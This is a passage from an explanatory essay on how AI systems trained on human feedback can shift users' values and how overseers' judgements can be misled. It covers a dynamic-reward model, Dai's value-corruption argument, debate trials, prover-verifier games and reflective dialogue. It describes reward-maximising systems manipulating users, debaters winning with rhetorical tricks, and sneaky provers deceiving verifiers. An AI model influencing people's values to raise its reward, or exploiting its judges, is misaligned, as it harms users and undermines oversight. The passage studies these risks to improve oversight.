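The shifts lasted two weeks, but the paper's claim that they grew stronger is doubtful because the last two ratings did not differ reliably. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme first ratings tend to drift anyway. The control average could hide this drift because it combines high and low ratings, which would drift in opposite directions. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. However, people rated the same events they had discussed, so a participant who heard a good excuse for the manager might judge him less harshly without caring less about fairness.

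Talking with a chatbot may also shift people's values when nobody has told it to persuade them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a comparison group. Each person completed three rounds of reading a dilemma, writing advice about it and filling in a questionnaire on their values. In the second round, before writing their advice, the chatbot groups talked with a chatbot introduced as a thinking partner, while the comparison group read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values that serve oneself, such as achievement and pleasure.

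Daily use is closer to the daughter's situation. In the experiment behind *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, randomly assigned to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic. Emotional support accounted for 43.1% of conversations in the personal group and 9.6% among people with no set topic. The researchers asked participants whether they would turn to an AI system, and whether they would turn to a person, in various situations. They conclude that such support shifts preferences even when people have not chosen it. The 28 days are the length of use, so they do not show how long a shift lasts after people stop.

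Recommender systems have shaped what people see for much longer, but the evidence on whether they change what people want is indirect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment in which changing the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users altered the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that recommendations make people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied.

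People can only choose from what a system shows them, so a change in what they consume does not necessarily mean their tastes have changed. Giving up Facebook removes friends' posts, news and advertising along with its recommendations. These results make it plausible that recommender systems change preferences, but they do not isolate a lasting change in anyone's values.

### A model in which values can change

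Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer a formal way to describe the problem. The standard model of a system that acts step by step, a Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. Theirs, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five elements:

- **States (s):** the situation outside the person.
- **Cognitive states (θ):** everything inside the person that affects how she evaluates things.
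- **Actions (a):** what the system can do.
- **A transition function:** the probability of each next situation and cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action.
- **Reward functions (R_θ):** one for each cognitive state, giving the score that a person in that state would assign to a step.

The system's action therefore affects both the world and the standard the person will use to judge it. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and moods in θ because current methods of learning from feedback cannot fully separate them from values. This means the model also covers judgements that people have been persuaded into.

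One way to measure a system's influence on a person's values is to compare how those values develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. By this measure, a training objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective changes how the person's values develop.

In one of their examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and one step without exposure turns him back. By his natural values, leaving him alone scores 10 and showing him conspiracy theories scores -100. By his influenced values, leaving him alone scores -100 and showing him conspiracy theories scores 100.

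Over three steps, leaving Bob alone scores 30 by the values he holds at each moment. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores -100 at the first step and 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100. A system that maximises this total will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though the same three exposures score -300 by his natural values.

The same scores can also describe a more welcome kind of influence. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She dislikes the nudge while tired but is glad of it once she has energy. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only the scores can give both answers. Diana's case is also open to dispute, because she might reasonably want some peace.

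### Old values and new values

For the daughter, suppose the system can either leave her values alone for a month or encourage her to put her own peace of mind first. By her old values, leaving them alone scores 10 and influencing them scores 4. By her new values, the scores are 3 and 20. If the change takes effect at the end of the first month, three rules give these results:

| Rule | Leave her values alone | Influence them | Choice |
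|---|---|---|---|
| Initial values, one month | 10 | 4 | Leave alone |
| Current values, one month | 10 | 4 | Leave alone |
| Current values, two months | 20 | 24 | Influence |
| Final values, one month | 10 | 20 | Influence |

The final-values rule compares a score of 10 under her original values with a score of 20 under her new ones. It never uses the 3, because she doesn't acquire the new values if the system leaves her alone. Suppose her new values scored the influence at 8 instead of 20. She would still be glad of the change, since 8 is more than 3, but a system following the rule would leave her alone because 8 is less than 10. The rule therefore favours making people enthusiastic, which is different from making changes they would endorse.

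Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The choices for Bob below assume that he starts with his natural values and that the system acts for three steps.

| Rule | Values that judge each step | Choice for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he holds at that moment | Influence | Rewards making him easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he holds at the end | Influence | Ignores objections from his earlier self |
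| Initial reward | Those he held at the start | Leave alone | Can lock in old values |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leave alone | Gives up on helping his values improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he holds at that moment, but the system may not alter their natural course | Leave alone | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those he holds now, one step at a time | Leave alone | Misses delayed harm |
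| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to hold | Leave alone | May allow nothing except inaction |

ParetoUD first rules out any policy that some possible version of Bob would rate below doing nothing. From the rest, it picks a policy to which no alternative is better for one version of Bob without being worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Kanwal and Tran criticise the rule for this caution, which could make a system useless in many real settings.

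Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final-reward rule because people judge a reply after reading it. They also list RLHF under the myopic rule because training scores each reply separately. A developer who has chosen a rule can rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward, but the mathematics does not determine which rule to choose.

The model also assumes that the developer knows how each action affects a person's values. In practice, the developer would have to estimate this. Carroll and other colleagues did so in simulations in an earlier study of preference shifts in recommender systems. They used past behaviour to infer users' preferences and how those preferences changed.

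### Learning to love jazz

The initial-values rule protects Bob, but it would work poorly for a man who could learn to love jazz. Suppose he scores an evening of familiar music at 5 and one of jazz at 1, but would score jazz at 9 after ten concerts. Over 50 evenings, familiar music totals 250 points and jazz 50 by his initial values. The jazz evenings total 370 if each is scored by the values he would hold at the time, with ten at 1 point and forty at 9.

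Suppose a music recommendation system follows the initial values of a listener who doesn't like jazz. It will never suggest jazz, and if a friend takes him to jazz concerts and he begins to enjoy them, it will steer him back to familiar music. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again each year what he likes may not help, because if the system has kept him away from jazz, he will still prefer what he knows.

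His initial values might include a wish to change. If he suspects he is missing something, he may give an evening of jazz 6 points for what it could teach him. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, which means acting on an early sense of a value one does not yet fully grasp. The model can represent such a wish only indirectly, by giving the right actions a high score. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score changes in their own values directly. That would help a man who wants to learn about jazz but not one who has never considered it.

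The initial-values rule can encourage a change that the person comes to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. A system that follows his initial values encourages him to become a poet and keeps him writing, even though he then scores every step at -10.

### Looking only one step ahead

Influence often costs something at first and pays later. If it costs c at the first step and gains g at each later one, compared with leaving the person alone, it pays over n steps when

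g(n - 1) > c

For the daughter, c is 6 and g is 10, so influence is worthwhile from the second month. For Bob, c is 110 and g is 90, so it is worthwhile from the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of values and a permanent change. If the average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, influence becomes worthwhile once the system plans far enough ahead.

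A shorter horizon therefore removes the incentive for influence that is rewarded only later. It also stops a system from learning to influence people in ways that take more steps than the horizon allows, such as slowly changing the daughter's outlook over many separately rated conversations.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans does not remove its incentive to influence people when the influence raises its score immediately. Suppose a clickbait headline scores 6 today but leaves the reader so disillusioned that every later day scores 1, while an honest headline scores 4 every day. A system that counts only the first day chooses clickbait, by 6 to 4, but one that counts the first two days chooses the honest headline, by 8 to 7. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

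The timing of the rating also matters. If the daughter rates a reply after it has changed what she wants, even a myopic system, which looks only one step ahead, compares 10 with 20 and chooses to influence her. Most single replies probably cannot change anyone's values that quickly. But if a developer collects one rating for a whole conversation, training treats the conversation as one step, and a long conversation has more opportunity to change her. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

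A system can also change people without any incentive to do so. If the chatbot's habit of sympathising alters the daughter's values as a side effect, the next round of training will fit her new values, no matter how short the chatbot's planning horizon is. Short horizons also have a drawback, because a tutor that plans only one answer ahead has little incentive to let a student struggle with a problem she could learn from.

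### Accidental and deliberate corruption of values

The computer scientist Wei Dai argued in 2018 that AI systems could corrupt human values in two ways, by accident and by design.

A system that is trying to help could still corrupt people's values by accident. Image classifiers often fail on pictures unlike those they were trained on, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool them. Dai suspects that human values also make sense only in a limited range of situations and give almost random answers outside it. A helpful system could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or invent pleasures more addictive than social media. By searching for whatever people like most, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. People might also ask it for a moral argument and receive one that is wrong but extremely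 persuasive.

One researcher replied that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and notice when an intuition has failed. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but noted that both can be wrong in the same direction. The check might work against human persuaders but fail against a system that searches much harder for weak points.

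Another commenter asked how someone's values could be wrong when they are the standard for judging everything else. Dai answered that some values are less arbitrary than others, such as those learned in familiar situations or supported by deep philosophical reasons, and that people could use these to judge the rest. Another objection was that if people can never recognise corrupted values, the problem has no solution, and if they can, they are immune. But recognising them can take time. Someone may recognise an addiction only after years, or when a friend points it out, and much of the harm comes before that.

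An aligned system might share its user's dislike of manipulation and try not to manipulate her. Dai replied that the system would still need her guidance on unfamiliar questions and might be unable to ask without influencing her answer. If it were too cautious, it would do little for her, but with too little caution it could corrupt her values despite trying not to.

Deliberate corruption happens when people use AI systems to change other people's values for their own benefit. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the intended values, but a defender has the much harder task of distinguishing manipulation from useful information. Blocking all outside messages would prevent manipulation, but it would also prevent moral learning. Dai adds that this loss is small for people who are sure of their values and large for people who are still working out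 what is right, so careful people are more exposed.

One critic thought avoiding such contests between AI systems was more important than looking for a defence specific to values. Dai suggested that the systems might cooperate or even merge, but expected the terms to reflect who was already winning. Other replies accepted the concern but disagreed about its urgency, and one noted that researchers who improve safety step by step alongside capabilities can leave the problem for later. Waiting is reasonable for the most extreme cases, but user ratings already give developers a simple measure of success that a system could raise by changing what users want.

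### When a change of values is legitimate

Suppose a man comes to love jazz by going to concerts, and a woman comes to love it after joining a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on her. They end up with the same taste, so an objection to her change alone must be to the process that caused it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes like hers nor prevent legitimate ones.

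Consent is part of the difference, since the man chose to keep going to concerts. But small steps can undermine consent. Suppose someone is offered a million dollars for each pill they take, and each pill makes them 1% more like a mass murderer. Taking one makes the next easier to accept, so they could consent to every pill and become someone they would have refused to become at the start. Consent is most meaningful when a person gives it before the process begins and understands where it may lead.

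Disclosure lets people watch for influence, but it may not protect them. Teng and colleagues describe an earlier study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after they were explicitly warned. In their own experiment, participants found the persuasive and control chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence, although equal ratings are only indirect evidence of that.

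The two jazz lovers also differ in how easily they could reverse the change. The man could leave a concert or stop going, while the cult made it hard for the woman to change course. However, being able to stop helps only people who still want to, and a change of values can remove that wish. Some worthwhile changes, such as becoming a parent, are also impossible to undo.

Endorsement is a stronger test if it must come from the person both before and after her values change. Kanwal and Tran ask whether a person endorses what happened once her values have changed. The daughter does, because the influence scores 20 under her new values and the alternative scores 3. Under her old values, the influence scores 4 and the alternative 10, so she would have rejected it. Jazz also scores below familiar music under the man's old values, so the question for his earlier self should be about the process,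 namely whether he would like to find out what others hear in jazz, knowing that it may change his taste.

Requiring people to endorse a change in their values both before and after it happens can protect bad values. A man who grew up despising his neighbours may never agree in advance to anything that would make him respect them. Kanwal and Tran also accept that intervention may be necessary when existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. A developer then has to defend the new values as well as the process.

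Kanwal and Tran propose three further limits. A system should not increase the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. It should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want, and keep their values within a set distance of a baseline, such as how those values would develop with a human tutor. The factual limit would not stop the daughter's chatbot if everything it told her about her tiredness was true.

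The mathematics of the distance limit has two flaws. Kanwal and Tran want to cap both the total change and its speed, but their formula for speed caps the distance from the baseline at each moment, so it allows a sudden change that stays within the cap. The formula also compares average values, so it might show no change if a system pushed people at random in opposite directions.

By these criteria, the daughter's change looks illegitimate. She agreed to talk about her father but not to change what she cared about, and nobody told her that the conversations might change that. She can stop at any time but no longer sees a reason to. Her earlier self would probably have objected, but a developer can be confident of that only if someone asked her before the conversations began.

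## Which remedies work against which error

Errors in human feedback have different causes, and a remedy for one can fail to fix another or make it worse. Asking the daughter about her values before she started talking with the chatbot would have let a developer tell whether those values later changed. It would not help with an annotator who misreads a reply, warms to its opening compliment or accepts a misleading statistic.

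### More annotators or more time

Extra annotators average out random errors, but extra time may be a better use of the same money. In the drift-diffusion example, one unhurried annotator takes about as long to choose between the care replies as 13 hurried ones combined. Without the compliment in reply B, a majority of the 13 picks the sound reply 82% of the time, compared with 88% for the unhurried annotator. With the compliment, the majority picks the sound reply 5% of the time and the unhurried annotator 83%.

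Giving raters more time can make their verdicts less accurate when a reply contains a misleading argument, such as a comparison of falls that leaves out the injury rate per person. Developers who pay raters to spend longer on each verdict therefore also need to give them checked facts.

Asking an annotator the same question twice requires one extra answer and shows how much her choices vary by chance. However, neither repeated questions nor response times show whether she consistently prefers flattery.

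### Letting judges say that they are unsure

Confidence ratings let a developer discard verdicts that the overseer doubts. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, tried this with 16 judges and hard questions from the QuALITY reading test. The pay scheme at first made it worth answering when a judge was at least 60% sure, and the researchers later raised this threshold to 75%. When judges had read arguments for both answers, the stricter scheme cut wrong answers from 20.4% to 13.3%, but also cut right answers from 72.8% to 60.6%.

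Judges therefore gave up about 12 right answers to avoid 7 wrong ones. This trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On the questions they answered, accuracy rose from 78% to 82%, which could have been chance. For the care replies, judges might even be more confident when they choose wrongly, because reply B sounds certain while reply A says the answer depends on missing facts.

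### The case for debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to judge answers that a person could not check alone. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards that system. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

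For example, a system defending reply B might cite the misleading comparison of falls at home and in care homes, and its opponent might point out that far more old people live at home. An annotator who would never have thought of this herself could then see at once why it matters.

Debate works only if the false case has a flaw that the opponent can find and explain in the space available. The judge must be able to recognise the flaw and must give it more weight than a confident tone. The opponent must be about as good at arguing as the liar, or it may lose despite being right. The question must also have a right answer. "Should the father move?" may not have one, but "Did reply B give a reason for ruling out home help?" does.

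### What the trials of debate found

Parrish and colleagues first found that single arguments did not help judges who had 90 seconds. In their two-turn experiment, professional writers added a rebuttal to each argument, and judges had up to five minutes per verdict. Under the original pay scheme, judges who saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before reading the rebuttals and 72.2% afterwards. Judges who saw only the passage and quotations from it were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. None of these differences was reliable. The time limit probably does not explain why the arguments and rebuttals did not help, since the best judges in a pilot typically took only one or two minutes per verdict.

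The judges in that experiment could search the passage themselves, so the arguments helped only if they added to what the judges could find on their own. Michael and colleagues instead gave the passage only to the debaters, who could show the judge short extracts that the software verified as genuine. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. For comparison, some judges questioned a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0.

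After each round, the judge stated how probable she thought each answer was and decided whether to continue. Her score was

log₂(probability she gave the right answer) - 0.05 × (number of times she continued)

Consultancy judges averaged -1.24, worse than the -1 they would have scored by ignoring the human consultant, entering 50% and stopping immediately. Debate judges averaged -0.89. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply, since a judge who gives the right answer only a 1% chance loses 6.6 points. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

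About two dozen debates ended in a wrong verdict. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so neither debater could answer her latest reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in such cases, a remedy for hurry that takes little effort. In 46% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

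The comparison has weaknesses, because the researchers introduced consultancy months after they began running debates and the group of debaters changed over time. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate showed no advantage. GPT-4 was a poor debater, though, and judges often caught it when it argued for the wrong answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a different result with stronger AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Language models debated QuALITY questions for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument and automatic checks on quotations. Human judges who could not see the story were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

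Khan and colleagues also measured whether truth gave a debater an advantage. They gave each model one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones, on the scale that chess uses. When two copies of a model debate, the chance that the right answer wins is

P(right answer wins) = 1/(1 + 10^(-(E_right - E_wrong)/400))

If debaters are rated equally when arguing for the right and wrong answers, the right answer wins half the time. A 200-point gap in its favor gives it a 76% chance, which matches the accuracy of the language models that judged one test. The researchers made debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This widened the gap, so judges became more accurate. The same selection made judges less accurate when they heard only a single consultant.

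This is the best evidence that pressure to persuade can help judges reach the truth when debaters face an opponent. However, the finding about persuasiveness comes from AI judges, and the researchers selected arguments without training the debaters. Word limits and checked quotations prevented debaters from winning by piling up claims or inventing evidence. Consultancies had the same total word limit and quotation checks, so these rules do not explain debate's advantage, but debate might do worse without them.

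Judges have few opinions of their own about a fictional story, but many people already had firm beliefs about COVID-19, the subject of the claims used in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Judges' accuracy in that study rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. The paper claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but its statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

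Average accuracy does not show whether the remaining mistakes are random or systematic. If judges are right 88% of the time because nearly all of them get the same 12% of questions wrong, training will reinforce those wrong answers. To tell which kind of mistake judges are making, a developer would have to show each debate to many of them.

### When debaters exploit the judge

Debate shows overseers the opposing case, but it also rewards any technique that wins. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate in which two AI models argued over which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story.

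In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique: anchoring its case on information introduced earlier, arguing at greater length, using professional jargon or including logical fallacies. The researchers assigned each technique to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing an innocent suspect in others, so that they could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of being right.

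The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If two sides would otherwise win equally often, the one using a technique would win 58.6% of the time. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. Hurry does not explain the shift, because participants had to spend a minimum time on each turn and the researchers excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute.

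Training could enlarge this effect. Suppose a policy uses such a technique half the time and, when it does, wins 58.6% of debates against an opponent that uses none. With τ at 0.25, the formula from earlier predicts that after training it will use the technique 80% of the time. The truth could still win if both sides learned the same techniques and their effects cancelled. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because only one side used a technique in each debate.

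The shift may also be larger than in ordinary debates. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the technique and moved none away. They also chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often thought guilty. Participants identified the culprit only about half the time, so the truth had little advantage to begin with.

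People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and the speaking order within each never changed, so the difference could reflect which cases were easier rather than a strong effect of first impressions.

Participants who correctly identified which side had used one of the techniques chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about this after the verdict, so people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges could work through a checklist covering evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments. For the care replies, the checklist could include whether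 each reply gives a reason for every option it rejects.

### Training answers that hurried people can check

Developers can also change the outputs so that a hurried person finds mistakes more easily. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary by training a model only to get the right answers to school maths problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions became so hard to follow that people given 45 seconds judged them less accurately than before.

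Their remedy trains a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The researchers divide problems with known answers into two sets, one for each model.
2. They train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use.
3. They tell the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one should write incorrect solutions that convince it.
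4. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, restart both models from their original state and repeat the process.

The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If a solution scores 0.6 above average, the reward is 0.6 when the solution suits the prover's role and -0.6 when it doesn't. Any solution that scores below average gets -1.

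In theory, this game can reach a point where the prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no sneaky prover can make the verifier accept an incorrect one. The proof assumes that the prover can learn any rule for answering, so real training only approximates this. Training worked with a verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. A verifier a tenth of that size made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

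The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. As training progressed, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from the model before training, and far more of them were correct. The method prevented the loss of clarity that training for correctness alone had caused.

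It may also have taught the sneaky prover to deceive people. In a pilot, ten contractors with one minute per solution judged the sneaky solutions from later rounds less accurately. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that a prover trained to write clear solutions solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to find the answer, and a translator learns to rewrite the solution, without changing the answer, so that a verifier can check it.

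In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single prover trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its low score. They used small models and did not test whether people could judge the translations more easily.

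Such a test would need to include wrong answers. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and the translator almost always kept the solver's answer. An explanation of a wrong answer loses 2 points if the verifier rates it below average, and less than 2 if the verifier rates it above average. This scoring gives the translator some incentive to make even a wrong answer look convincing.

Prover–verifier training also needs problems with known answers, so a developer could not apply it directly to advice about the father. A model trained on many subjects with checkable answers might learn to write clearly about other subjects too, but Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

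### Helping people to reflect

An annotator who has never thought about a question may need help forming a view. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a language model guide people through this process. A person comments on examples of an AI agent's behaviour. The model suggests which features she seems to care about and others she might consider, and she explains whether they matter. She then answers a question about the example that is hardest for the model to classify. Another language model uses the whole conversation to predict her verdicts on new cases.

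In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples behaved respectfully towards the other agents. The reflective system predicted their verdicts with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In another study, nine people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and the accuracies were 65% and 53%. The conversations lasted about 16 minutes in the apple study and 18 in the car study, far longer than an annotator usually gets. In the car study, an ordinary small neural network trained on 30 of a person's verdicts reached 79%.

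It is less clear that reflection brought people closer to their own values. Blair and colleagues found that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" how participants defined respect. After the conversation, participants gave the verdicts used to score the system's predictions, so it may have predicted those verdicts better partly because it had influenced them. If the system suggested to the daughter that carers often neglect their own needs, she might adopt that idea and then confirm its prediction.

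A developer could check for steering by randomly giving people different suggestions about the same examples. If people's definitions followed the suggestions they were given, the conversation would be creating their preferences more than clarifying them. Asking for their verdicts before the conversation and again some weeks later would show what had changed and whether the change lasted. The developer should not choose all the suggestions, because a list that left out the father's wishes could steer the daughter even if each item on it was reasonable.

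### AI critics, written principles and automatic checks

An AI critic points out flaws in a reply before a person judges it. For reply B, it might note that the reply gives no reason against home help, which an annotator can confirm in seconds. She still has to judge whether a criticism is correct and how much it matters. A lone critic, like a consultant, argues unopposed, so it can make a sound reply look bad. Critics trained on whether people accept their criticisms could learn to be persuasive instead of accurate.

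People overseeing an AI system that is usually right can also struggle to use help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of such oversight and concludes that giving people meaningful assistance is difficult. Showing annotators the criticism only after they have made their own judgement may reduce anchoring, as delaying recommendations did in experiments by Swaroop and colleagues.

Critics can also help produce the reward itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's position or argument, and the judge's verdict becomes the training label. The paper cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate succeeded most often, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

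AI feedback based on written principles replaces most human judgments with a model's. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, is the best-known example. A developer might write that advice should consider the person whose life it affects, and a model would then use that principle to choose between the care replies. The model can read both replies in full, so the annotator's deadline no longer matters. But people still have to choose the principles, decide which takes priority when they conflict, and check that the model applies them as intended.

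Whether an AI judge does better than a human one depends on the model and the task. In Khan and colleagues' debates, AI judges reached 76% accuracy and people 88%. The order and length of arguments also biased the AI judges, so the researchers had them judge each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time. On COVID-19 claims, models told to imitate particular people reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Khan and colleagues used models that are now old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting concern is that one AI judge can repeat the same mistake across millions of verdicts, and a model trained on those verdicts can learn to exploit it.

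Automatic checks avoid persuasion altogether where they fully cover the task. For example, flattery does not affect a program that adds up the cost of home help. But people must still decide what to check, and Liu and colleagues note that an incomplete check can accept outputs that fail at the intended task. The unreadable maths solutions show another limit, since a check on the final answer did not reward the model for writing clearly. For the care question, a program could confirm that a cited statistic exists, but someone would still have to judge whether it was the right one to cite.

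### Matching remedies to errors

| Remedy | Random error | First impressions | Misleading arguments | Changed preferences | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More annotators | Averages it out | No help | No help | No help | Pay for each verdict |
| More time | Reduces it | Reduces them | Can worsen them without the missing facts | No help | Slower verdicts |
| Repeated questions | Reveals it | Misses stable ones | Misses them | Help only if first asked before the influence | Extra verdicts |
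| Confidence ratings | Some help | Unreliable | Unreliable | No help | Loses right verdicts too |
| Debate | Some help | Partial, since style still sways judges | Helps if the judge can recognise the flaw | No help | Longer sessions, skilled opponents |
| Prover–verifier training | Makes mistakes easier to see | Untested | Promising in school maths | No help | Known answers, some loss of accuracy |
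| Reflective dialogue | Some help | Probably reduces them | Depends on the guide | Can cause them | 16 to 18 minutes per person |
| AI critics | Some help | Can draw attention to substance | Help if the criticism is right | No help | Someone must check the critic |
| AI feedback from principles | Makes verdicts more uniform | The AI judge may have its own | The AI judge may accept them | Avoids relying on the user's new values | Writing and auditing the principles |
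| Automatic checks | Remove it where complete | Remove them where complete | Remove them where complete | Cannot judge them | Cover few questions of value |

Debate and extra time work well together, because a rebuttal gives the judge information and extra time lets the judge use it. More annotators then reduce the random error that remains. None of these steps would detect that six months of conversation with the chatbot had changed the daughter's values. Detecting this change requires a record of what she valued beforehand and someone other than the chatbot to ask her about it.

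### Acting cautiously when verdicts are doubtful

A developer who cannot tell whether quick verdicts favour the better reply can still decide how strongly to train on them. Suppose the policy starts by giving unsound advice 10% of the time. In the earlier examples, hurried verdicts favoured the sound reply by 0.5 points without the compliment and the flattering reply by 0.91 with it. Training would then produce these shares of unsound advice:

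| Strength of training | If verdicts favour the sound reply | If verdicts favour the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Mild (τ = 1) | 6% | 22% |
| Strong (τ = 0.25) | 1.5% | 81% |

Strong training does much more damage when the verdicts are wrong than good when they are right. If the aim is to minimise unsound advice, strong training is the best of the three options only when the developer is more than 92% sure that the verdicts favour the sound reply. Mild training is best between 76% and 92%. Below 76%, it is better to leave such pairs out. These thresholds depend on the illustrative gaps, but the general reason for caution is that a 10% share can grow far more than it can shrink.

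Disagreement among annotators can signal doubt, and the cautious reward models that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested use it to avoid replies that some people would find unacceptable. But a compliment that sways every annotator produces no disagreement, so the developer still needs to run the slower test on a sample of each type of question. If the slower verdicts usually match the quick ones, stronger training is justified for that type.

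Leaving out the care replies is cautious, but the policy will still give unsound advice 10% of the time. Instead of discarding those replies, a developer can apply more demanding remedies to them, such as debate or a longer reflective session.

When people's verdicts are a poor guide to what they would endorse on reflection, the system can also give cautious advice by listing the missing facts and favouring steps that are easy to reverse. For the daughter, that could mean suggesting a month of help at home before her father gives up his house, provided he is safe enough there.
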